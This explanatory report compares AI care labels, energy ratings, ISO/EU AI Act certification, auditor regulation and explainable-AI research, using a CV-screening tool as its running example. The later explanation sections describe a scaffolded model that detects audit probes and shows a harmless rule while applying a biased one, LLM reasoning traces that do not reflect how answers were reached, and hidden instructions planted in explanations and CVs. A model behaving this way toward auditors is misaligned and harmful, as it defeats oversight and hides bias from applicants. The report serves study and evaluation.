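
For the recruitment firm, the label's main limit is that it covers only the method. Suppose the software company trains the same method, with the same program, on two archives of old applications, one from managers who chose fairly and one from managers who turned away most women. The two models would carry identical care labels. A high reliability grade could even be bad news. The junction tree gets its A because the model is guaranteed to recover the distribution the data came from, so if that distribution contains prejudice against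 women, a reliable method will learn it. Morik and colleagues mention theoretical insights about bias as part of reliability, but no theory of a method can show what a particular firm's managers did.

### Model cards and fact sheets

Model cards and fact sheets, which date from 2019, have the opposite strengths to care labels because they describe a particular model for a particular use. Unlike a care label, the CV tool's model card could show that the model learned from 50,000 applications for office jobs, how often it was right on test data, and how the results differed between women and men.

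These documents have no built-in check. IBM's researchers presented fact sheets as "supplier's declarations of conformity", which are first-party statements in ISO/IEC terms. To warn against relying on such descriptions, Morik and colleagues cite a study of recommendation software in which simple baselines beat top-tier methods and the researchers could not reproduce many published results. The study is a strong argument for independent testing, but it only partly supports care labels, because it concerned how well methods performed on real tasks. Checking a method's theoretical properties on artificial data wouldn't have caught the problem.

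*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) reports that model cards have become the main format in which developers document AI models, and that their readers are often developers too. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group, reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 21 empirical studies in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024). The studies gave only mixed support to the ideas that documentation informs people about risks, helps teams work together and makes developers think about ethics.

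A firm choosing a screening tool would learn more from an honestly written model card than from a care label, because the card describes the model the firm would use. But the firm would have to understand the card and trust the supplier to be honest.

### From methods to trained networks

To label neural networks, the Dortmund group had to move closer to model cards. For the 2021 paper, which extended an early version of the scheme, Morik and colleagues looked for theory that would distinguish one type of network from another. They found the known bounds too general for this and too computationally demanding. They therefore labelled trained models, each on a specific data set, and put accuracy back on the label.

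They compared four image-recognition models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

| Model | Accuracy | Billion operations per image | Million parameters | Training energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52% | 1.43 | 61.10 | 2.47 |
| VGG11 | 69.02% | 15.23 | 132.86 | 18.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 3.64 | 11.69 | 6.55 |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 74.04% | 0.45 | 5.48 | 35.13 |

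Each grade depends on which quarter of the field a model falls into. With only four models, the best in each column gets an A and the worst a D. MobileNetV3 gets an A for accuracy, operations and parameters, but a D for training energy because it went through the training data 600 times, compared with 90 for ResNet-18.

Ranking distorts the size of the differences between models. ResNet-18 gets a B for accuracy and VGG11 a C, although they are less than one percentage point apart. AlexNet is more than twelve points below VGG11 but also only one grade lower. As Morik and colleagues say, a wider range of models would improve the ranking, but a model's grade would then change whenever somebody added a competitor.

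The lower half of the label holds measurements, which show why it is worth running the software. MobileNetV3 needs about a third as many operations per image as AlexNet, yet on an ordinary processor it took 28.01 milliseconds per image, compared with 10.52 for AlexNet. A buyer who relied on the operation counts would have expected MobileNetV3 to be faster. Morik and colleagues suspect that the standard software they used wasn't tuned for the hardware.

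Robustness tests replaced the bound checks. They distorted the images with effects such as blur, altered sequences of frames step by step, and added small changes designed to fool the model. ResNet-18 received Cs and Ds, from which Morik and colleagues conclude that it shouldn't be used where safety is critical. MobileNetV3 received As and Bs, but on the frame sequences its answer changed from one frame to the next 7% of the time, close to ResNet-18's 8%. The paper also concludes that neural networks in general are too fragile for safety-critical work, which a reader is unlikely to infer from an A for robustness.

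### One grade for everything

The group's later energy-style labels, which Fischer and colleagues showed to practitioners, add an overall grade. The two examples from the interviews illustrate the difficulty:

| | MobileNetV3 Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Robustness (accuracy on distorted images) | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per image | 0.61 watt-seconds | 1.64 watt-seconds |
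| Running time | 1.29 seconds | 2.35 seconds |

The model with the A makes almost twice as many mistakes as the model with the C. It gets the better grade because it uses less energy and runs faster. That weighting may be right for a phone app that identifies garden plants, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a CV-screening tool, where a mistake can deny somebody a job and the electricity costs very little.

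Users of the labelling software can change how much each property counts towards the overall grade, which partly solves this problem. But two organisations could then give the same model different grades, and each could defend its choice. Fischer and colleagues warn that somebody could use this flexibility to hide a model's weaknesses, for example by making it look greener than it is.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

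The Dortmund labels remain at the research stage. *AI Labels*, an article from the Lamarr Institute, which is behind the labels, describes those in the interviews as prototypes and says that no single label will suit every audience. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) finds that energy labels for AI in general are "still in their infancy" and that the industry has no commonly used standard label.

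The most developed scheme is probably the AI Energy Score. Salesforce, a business software company, launched it in February 2025 with the AI company Cohere, Carnegie Mellon University and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. It began with public ratings for 166 models. Each model gets one to five stars for the energy it uses on one of ten tasks, such as writing text or classifying images. Hugging Face says the testers use the same 1,000 data points for each task and the same type of processor so that the results are comparable. They recalculate the stars about every six months, so a model's rating can fall even if the model hasn't changed.

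Hugging Face describes its star ratings in two ways that can give different results. One divides the range of energy use into five equal bands, and the other gives five stars to the 20% of models that use the least energy. Suppose five models use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 units of energy. Equal bands would give the first four models five stars, because the last model stretches the range, while equal shares of models would give each model a different number of stars.

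Accuracy has no effect on the stars, and Hugging Face tells users to look it up separately. This is more transparent than mixing accuracy into an overall grade, but it leaves the buyer with more work. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*, the project tests open models automatically, while closed models go through a secure software package. Whoever uploads the log files for a closed model must attest that the results are accurate, so the stars for closed models have much in common with a supplier's declaration.

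Other projects publish measurements without reducing them to a label. The ML.ENERGY Leaderboard ranks open models by measured energy use. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced a third version in February 2026. It covers newer models and "reasoning" tasks, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

Such figures are less useful than they seem for predicting an organisation's electricity use. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) simulates the use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at Australian universities. In the simulations, the most demanding 10% of requests account for about 60% of the energy, and one visible question can set off several hidden calls to the language model. Multiplying a typical figure per question by the number of questions would underestimate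 present consumption by a factor of about 3.4. The simulations have wide margins of error, but the reasoning applies to any label that gives one energy figure per use.

Some companies have also designed their own labels. *AI nutrition labels*, from the business school IMD, describes one by Twilio, which sells communications software. Twilio introduced its "AI Nutrition Facts" label in 2023 because model cards seemed too technical for many of its more than 300,000 customers. Every Twilio product that uses generative AI needs a completed label before it can move beyond the pilot stage. The label's audience is similar to the care label's, but Twilio fills in the labels for its own products.

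In the EU, public authorities are mostly interested in energy. Providers of general-purpose AI models have to document how much energy their models consume, and those who don't know the figure may base it on the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission has also consulted on how to measure AI's energy use, partly to help design a possible energy and emissions label, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports. But Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* that the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label.

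The Commission is further along with labels for data centres. In September 2026 it proposed a rating scheme for those with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity, and The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027. The grades run from A to G and cover energy and water efficiency, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. Because the grade applies to the data centre, two CV-screening tools running there would share it even if they treated applicants very differently.

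## What do today's certification and assurance schemes check?

A certificate can be only distantly related to a product, as a data-centre grade is. Some schemes examine the organisation that makes the product, some examine the development process, and only a few test the product itself. The badges look similar on a supplier's website, so the recruitment firm's director has to find out what the certifier examined.

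### Certifying the organisation

The main standard for organisations, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation keeps control of its AI. BSI, the British Standards Institution, publishes the UK's standards and also sells certification. Its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for managing AI systems, focused on good governance across an organisation.

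A company that wants the certificate first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It then sets a policy, names the people responsible, assesses risks and likely effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. The certifier's auditors read the records, interview staff and check that they follow the procedures.

None of this determines how good a product has to be. Suppose the software company's procedure requires staff to compare selection rates before each release. They find that the tool shortlists women at two-thirds of the rate for men, and they record the gap. A manager accepts the risk and gives written reasons. A strict auditor might question those reasons, but the standard sets no minimum selection rate, so the company could keep its certificate and sell the tool unchanged.

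A company that logs complaints and employs someone to act on them will probably fix a fault sooner than a company that doesn't. The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence about how the supplier will handle a problem, though weak evidence about whether the tool has one.

Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports that the facial-recognition company Corsight holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has also obtained a BSI mark for its technology. For the mark, BSI tested the AI on controlled data sets, looked for bias and examined how well it handled poor-quality data. Corsight's decision to seek the mark suggests that its ISO certificate, which covers management, had not established whether the product worked.

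The article calls Corsight's management certificate an "accreditation", which is a common mistake. Accreditation applies to the certifier. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* now lists accreditation for this work from UKAS and its American and Dutch counterparts. A buyer with no technical knowledge can email to ask which body accredited the certifier.

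### From legal requirement to CE mark

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the product because its requirements apply to each high-risk system. It follows the pattern of older EU product-safety law and leads to the same CE mark that appears on toys. For the CV-screening tool, the route has six steps:

1. The software company classifies the tool. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, place CV screening under point 4(a) of Annex III, which makes it high-risk.
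2. The company works out what the Act requires of the tool. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company itself also needs a quality management system.
3. It looks for harmonised standards that turn these requirements into specific tasks. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request.
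4. If it follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, it gains a *presumption of conformity* with the legal requirements that the standard covers.
5. It assesses the tool's conformity itself, which the Act calls *internal control*. For some other systems a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated, has to take part.
6. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

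The presumption in step 4 matters because the Act mostly describes outcomes and processes. Without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and every assessor would have to judge that proof from scratch. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that a provider who follows a cited standard can point to a shared method instead of defending its own line by line. The provider still has to comply with the law, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden of proof shifts to public authorities. An authority that doubts the tool therefore has to show what is wrong with it.

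Bisconti and Galisai also explain how a standard gains this power. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission scrutinise the mapping. The standard takes legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, but sellers can blur the difference between publication and citation. When BSI published the British edition of the first such AI standard, EN 18286, on 23 July 2026, it announced that the standard provided presumption of conformity. The Commission's decision citing EN 18286 appeared on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that relied on BSI's announcement during those almost twelve weeks would have claimed a legal advantage it didn't yet have.

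### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the Act divides high-risk systems by use. The dates below are those of the July 2026 amendments:

| System | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the EU's own common specifications and chooses internal control | 2 December 2027 |
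| Other Annex III uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts | Whoever the law for that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

Many papers, such as Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, give August 2026 for the first two rows because they were published before the amendments.

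The software company checks the CV tool itself, and nobody outside the company has to test it before it goes on sale. Under internal control, the company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design and monitoring of the tool match that documentation. In ISO/IEC terms, this is a first-party check that ends in a declaration.

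According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because certifiers had little experience with such systems. That was a fair description of the market, and authorities can still investigate a tool after its release. But a wrongly rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether or not certifiers were ready, and the company that wants to sell the tool decides whether it complies.

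The CE mark looks the same whoever did the assessment, except that a notified body's identification number follows it if one took part. The director shouldn't expect a number on a recruitment tool. The CE mark on such a tool means that the supplier has declared its own product compliant, even if a salesperson calls the tool "EU-certified" because of the mark.

Biometric providers face more scrutiny. The certification company DEKRA announced that it was the first body authorised to assess biometric systems under the Act. BSI then received a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body in March (BSI, 2026). It evaluates the provider's technical documentation, quality management system and supporting evidence. Much of this work is reading what the provider has written, but the Act also gives notified bodies access to the provider's data sets, and they must run their own tests if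 the provider's tests don't satisfy them.

### What the standards cover so far

Even a software company that wants to follow harmonised standards will find most of them unfinished. A list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, includes EN 18286 among the published standards and shows several others as drafts. Nannini and colleagues describe the same programme as it stood early in 2026. Applied to the CV tool, the main standards would answer quite different questions:

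| Subject | Standard | Question about the CV tool | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Does the company have an orderly process for building and monitoring it? | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Has the company identified the harm a wrong rejection does, and acted on it? | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229 | Can a recruiter understand a score, overrule it and trace it later? | Draft |
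| Bias | prEN 18283 | How should the company measure and reduce differences between groups? | Draft |
| Data sets | prEN 18284 | Do the 50,000 old applications suit the purpose? | Draft in early 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Can somebody manipulate the tool, for instance through hidden text in a CV? | Draft |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft. EN 18286, the only cited standard in the table, is the one furthest from the tool's behaviour. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) names hiring as a key example of high-risk AI and warns that biased decisions can ruin lives. But the standard covers the provider's quality management system, so following it gives no presumption that the CV tool is accurate or fair.

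EN 18286 goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 in one respect. BSI explains that ISO/IEC 42001 covers governance across an organisation, while EN 18286 sets out the quality management that the Act requires for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and validation. It therefore belongs with the schemes that examine a development process. An assessor can use it to check whether the software company validated the CV tool and kept the results, but a carefully validated tool can still be mediocre.

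CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the rest. A draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, and then a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that certain delayed AI standards could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafters will deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. Nannini and colleagues count six drafts on this fast track, planned for completion in the last quarter of 2026.

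According to the law firm CMS, several members of the drafting committee objected that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their worry seems justified for a subject like bias, where experts disagree about what to measure. If commenters find a mistake in a draft and the drafters leave it for the next version, companies that follow the published text could still gain the presumption once the Commission cites it. But without a standard, each company chooses its own method for measuring bias, which is not much better for applicants.

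### Why a general standard can't set the pass mark

Even when the drafts are finished, the director won't learn from them how accurate a CV tool has to be. Bisconti and Galisai argue that standards for AI in general can require tests, documentation and oversight, but can't set performance thresholds that suit every field. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a diagnostic tool for doctors. They propose a second layer of standards for particular uses, which would add thresholds to the general test methods. A clinical profile, for example, could set the minimum share of ill patients that a triage tool must detect.

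The argument is persuasive for accuracy, because the harm an error does depends heavily on what the tool is used for. It also means two providers can follow the same general standard and sell tools of very different quality. Until someone writes a profile for recruitment, providers largely set their own pass marks, and a buyer can learn more from the pass mark a provider chose than from the fact that its tool met it.

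Conformity assessment relies on two laboratories getting the same result when they run the same test, but some AI systems give different outputs for identical inputs. Bisconti and Galisai suggest defining reproducibility as stability of the measured property instead of identical output. Suppose a laboratory runs a CV-screening tool ten times on the same 500 applications, and each run shortlists between 78% and 82% of the candidates whom experienced recruiters consider strong. A second laboratory that measures 79% has reproduced the result, even if no two shortlists are identical, whereas a measurement of 65% would be a failure to reproduce it and would need investigation.

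Results can be stable on average while outcomes for some individuals depend on chance. In this invented example, an applicant near the cut-off might make the shortlist in five runs out of ten. She would have good reason to complain, even though the overall figure would barely change.

### Testing the system itself

Some schemes examine how a system performs. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment* describes a service that checks whether data are representative, how accurate a model is, whether it treats populations differently and how well it withstands change. The service is for companies that develop or deploy AI and want independent evidence to show others. Among the schemes BSI sells, it comes closest to what the recruitment firm needs, because an assessor could compare the CV tool's results for women and men.

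The result's usefulness depends on details that a badge leaves out. BSI offers assurance that systems "meet defined expectations", so the director should ask who defined them, which version BSI tested, and whose CVs it used. In Corsight's case, BSI confirmed the company's claims about its own product. This verification is useful to a police force that suspects exaggerated marketing, but the force would still need an evaluation on images from its own cameras.

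BSI has since widened its range. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports three areas in October 2026: high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management. One certifier can therefore sell quite different kinds of evidence under one name, such as evidence of how a language model performs and evidence of how a company manages risk. A purchaser who sees only "BSI" and "AI" on a website can't tell which scheme the supplier bought.

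German and Austrian organisations are building similar services:

- Germany's TÜV companies, best known for inspecting cars, will start a joint programme for certifying AI systems in 2027. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, reports that it offers three kinds of test. The pilots involved a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a product called CoPilot Pflege, and the organisers will use the experience to settle the final criteria.
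- TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the University of Linz, already certifies AI systems under its own scheme, according to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from TÜV Austria.
- MISSION KI offers a voluntary German quality standard. VDE's *MISSION KI* explains that public purchasers can use its uniform criteria to compare AI products.
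- Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published a draft audit framework called A5 and took comments until 31 August 2026, as usd's *A5* (2026) reports. The office also goes by the initials BSI, so a "BSI framework" may come from a German government agency or a British standards body.

Some of this work builds on earlier research, such as the assessment catalogue in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Houben, Mock and colleagues, 2023), produced at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS. For small buyers, MISSION KI's aim of allowing comparison may matter most. A director choosing between three suppliers gains little from their certificates if each comes from a scheme with different tests.

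### When the product is an agent

Some newer recruitment products are *agents*, which Nannini and colleagues describe as AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. A recruitment agent may rank candidates, book interviews through a calendar and draft rejection emails. AICPA, the accountants' body, and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, have had a scheme for certifying agents since October 2026.

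An agent is harder to certify than a model that returns a score, because the certifier has to consider the systems the agent can access as well as its conclusions. An agent with access to the firm's email can reject 300 job applicants before a recruiter notices. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, its data, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

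Drift also limits how long any test result stays valid. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to decide in advance which changes call for a new evaluation, because repeating every test after every update would cost too much. This is sensible, but the certificate's reader then depends on a rule she may never see. If the software company replaces the language model inside its agent in March, a certificate from January describes a product it no longer uses.

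### Who checks the auditors?

AI companies in the United States have promised to bring in outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026. This can improve on self-assessment if the auditors are independent of the companies that hire them. It also increases demand for AI auditing, which barely exists as a profession.

The British government is mainly concerned with the auditors themselves. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The roadmap describes the quality of what these companies sell as unclear, and none of the existing certifications of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that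 could cause harm.

The government considered three ways to improve this market. It could certify or register individual auditors, certify processes such as bias audits, or accredit auditing firms. It chose to begin with individuals. Process certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, approval took six months to a year on average. Certifying a method for auditing AI could also suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. The government also found too few standards to accredit firms against.

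The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products. The policy may eventually help the recruitment firm find a competent auditor, but it won't provide a list of approved CV tools.

In June 2026 the government announced a consortium to carry out the plan. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out the consortium's work. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the group, whose members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. In the first year they are to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for auditors' access to information. They will also make recommendations on data standards and the profession's future. As a member, BSI helps define good assurance while also selling it, so it has both practical knowledge and a commercial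 interest.

Access to information may be the most important of these topics for buyers. The roadmap describes levels of access ranging from a system's full inner workings to only the relevant documents. Companies often withhold information because they worry about trade secrets or security. Two equally qualified auditors could therefore both report that they had "independently assessed" the CV tool, even if one had tested it on thousands of applications and the other had only read documents the supplier chose.

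Most organisations buy AI instead of building it, as the trade association techUK points out in *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, and purchasing teams have begun to write AI governance into contracts. A small recruitment firm has less bargaining power than a bank or a ministry, but it can still refuse to buy unless it sees the auditor's report, including the results and what access the auditor had.

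## What can explanations tell experts and lay users?

A supplier that won't share an auditor's report may still offer explanations, since software can generate one for every applicant at little cost. The recruitment firm would then have reasons for each score without anyone having inspected the tool. How useful those reasons are depends on how the software produces them and whether recruiters can use them to catch mistakes.

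### From points tables to written reasons

Some models need no separate explanation. If a tool gives an applicant 3 points for each year of experience and 10 for a degree, a recruiter can add up the score by hand and see where it came from. Such a model is readable by design, at least while it stays small, but a points table with 400 rows is no easier to understand than the deep decision trees Morik and colleagues warned about.

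For more complicated models, developers usually apply an explanation tool after training. Besides counterfactuals, such as the advice about one more internship, Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes two types that are common in software for supporting decisions:

- A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the result, such as "employment gap: minus 9 points".
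- An *example-based explanation* shows similar cases, perhaps five earlier applicants with much the same CV whom the tool also rejected.

Language models can also produce explanations in prose. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, distinguish a *reasoning trace*, the text a model generates before its answer, from a *post-hoc explanation*, which it generates afterwards to justify the answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. A recruitment agent built on a language model could give the firm a fluent paragraph about every rejected applicant.

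### Splitting a score between two features

SHAP, one of the best-known attribution tools, uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value was originally a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. SHAP divides a model's score among its features in the same way.

Suppose a very simple CV tool considers only whether an applicant has relevant experience and whether she has a training certificate. It gives these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

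| | No certificate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| **No experience** | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Experience** | 0.5 | 0.8 |

An applicant with both scores 0.8, which is 0.6 more than an applicant with neither. How much of the 0.6 comes from her experience depends on which feature we add first. Starting from 0.2, experience adds 0.3 and the certificate then adds another 0.3. In the opposite order, the certificate adds only 0.1 and experience then adds 0.5. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

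$$\phi_{\text{experience}} = \frac{0.3 + 0.5}{2} = 0.4 \qquad \phi_{\text{certificate}} = \frac{0.3 + 0.1}{2} = 0.2$$

The two values add up to 0.6, so they account for the whole difference. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. With 20 features there are more than a million such sets, so in practice software often estimates the values from a sample.

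The firm learns that experience counted twice as much as the certificate for this applicant. If beginners can pick up the job in a week, the firm has good reason to question the tool.

But the numbers are easy to misread. Without the certificate, the applicant's score would drop from 0.8 to 0.5, a loss of 0.3 rather than the 0.2 attributed to the certificate, because this tool scores the two features more highly in combination. With a cut-off of 0.6, a recruiter who subtracted 0.2 from 0.8 would wrongly conclude that she could make the shortlist without the certificate. A counterfactual would have shown that she would be rejected.

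The attributions also don't show whether 0.8 is the right score. The calculation uses only the tool's four scores, not information about how anyone performed in the job. If applicants with both features usually turned out to be poor employees, the attributions would still be 0.4 and 0.2. To find out whether the tool is right on average, the firm would need to compare many applicants' scores with their later job performance.

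Many models can't score a CV with a feature missing, so explanation software often fills the gap with values from other CVs. The attributions then depend partly on which values it uses.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the reader, and *faithful* if it describes what the model relied on. Suppose the CV tool marks down applicants from certain postcodes, but the explanation shown to the recruiter is that they lack leadership experience. That explanation is plausible, since many applicants do lack it, but it isn't faithful.

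In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how somebody could produce this mismatch on purpose. LIME, like SHAP, tests how a model reacts to altered inputs. Many of these inputs are odd, because the software mixes values that rarely occur together, such as an age of 22 and 25 years of experience. A dishonest supplier can train a second model to recognise the odd CVs and then combine two scoring rules:

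$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real CV} \\ g(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a biased rule and $g$ a harmless one. The model scores real applicants with $f$, but the explanation software mostly tests and describes $g$. Slack and colleagues built such a model from data about criminal defendants. Its decisions depended only on race, yet the explanations could rank an irrelevant feature as the most important.

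An auditor who relied on the attributions would miss the bias, but other evidence could reveal it. Real applicants still get the biased scores, so comparing selection rates for the affected groups would show a gap. An auditor with access to the code might also find the switch between the two rules. Explanation software that tests only realistic CVs should be harder to fool, because the supplier's second model would be less able to distinguish the test CVs from real applications.

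Language models can give unfaithful explanations without anyone intending it. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which the reasoning trace did not reflect how the model reached its answer. Other work they cite found only a loose connection between the correctness of a trace and the correctness of the answer. In an experiment they describe, people who saw responses in isolation trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with faithful ones. A supplier's survey in which recruiters call the explanations convincing is therefore no evidence that they are faithful.

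### Better decisions or just more trust?

Haag combined the results of 27 articles about classification tasks, in which people choose between set options such as "shortlist" and "reject". In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no help. But in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, explanations added little to AI advice alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. The real gain from explanations may be even smaller, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger improvements. The type of explanation made no significant difference on average.

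Explanations are more clearly linked to trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) analysed 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI, and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and users' trust. Greater trust is desirable only if the systems deserve it, which this correlation can't establish.

A Vienna project they describe suggests that other cues can matter more to trust than explanations. Residents helped to create a tool that showed their personal carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it had little effect on their trust, which came largely from knowing that researchers, not a company, had made the tool. This fits Knowles and Richards' view that the public relies on whoever stands behind a system.

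Explanations can also raise trust through their wording. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts produced by explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, with and without an explanatory text written by a language model. On a five-point scale, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the prediction by 0.26. The predictions were the same in both conditions, and the experiment didn't test whether people had understood the charts or could recognise a bad prediction. The prompt also included an instruction to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. One text mentioned that heat maps had helped factory inspectors find more defects, so some of the extra trust may have come from promotional claims like this.

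### Lay users and wrong advice

For the recruitment firm, the important test is what people do when the AI is wrong. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The AI was right about 73% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw feature attributions, shown as table highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people.

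The text was very persuasive to people with no experience of AI. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched to its answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% of the time if it was wrong. People with AI experience who read the same kind of text switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, respectively, so they resisted more bad advice but also rejected more good advice. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis and need confirmation.

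Many participants barely read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of them, and 87% of those tested missed it. That may partly be because it was the easiest case and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But participants generally spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. If a CV tool has the same bias as the recruiter using it, the recruiter probably won't study the explanation that might expose it.

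Palod and colleagues tested explanations by language models on people who couldn't easily check the answers. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. The AI's answer was right for four problems and wrong for the other four. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation:

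| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

*False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong, it equals $w/(r+w)$, where $r$ and $w$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted.

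Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation at all. Reasoning traces left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and increased acceptance of right ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, and arguments on both sides lowered it by about seven. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

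Participants could not reliably tell which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided arguments as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly describes earlier research in which people tended to believe plausible long explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, instead of with every recommendation.

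### Telling people about the limits

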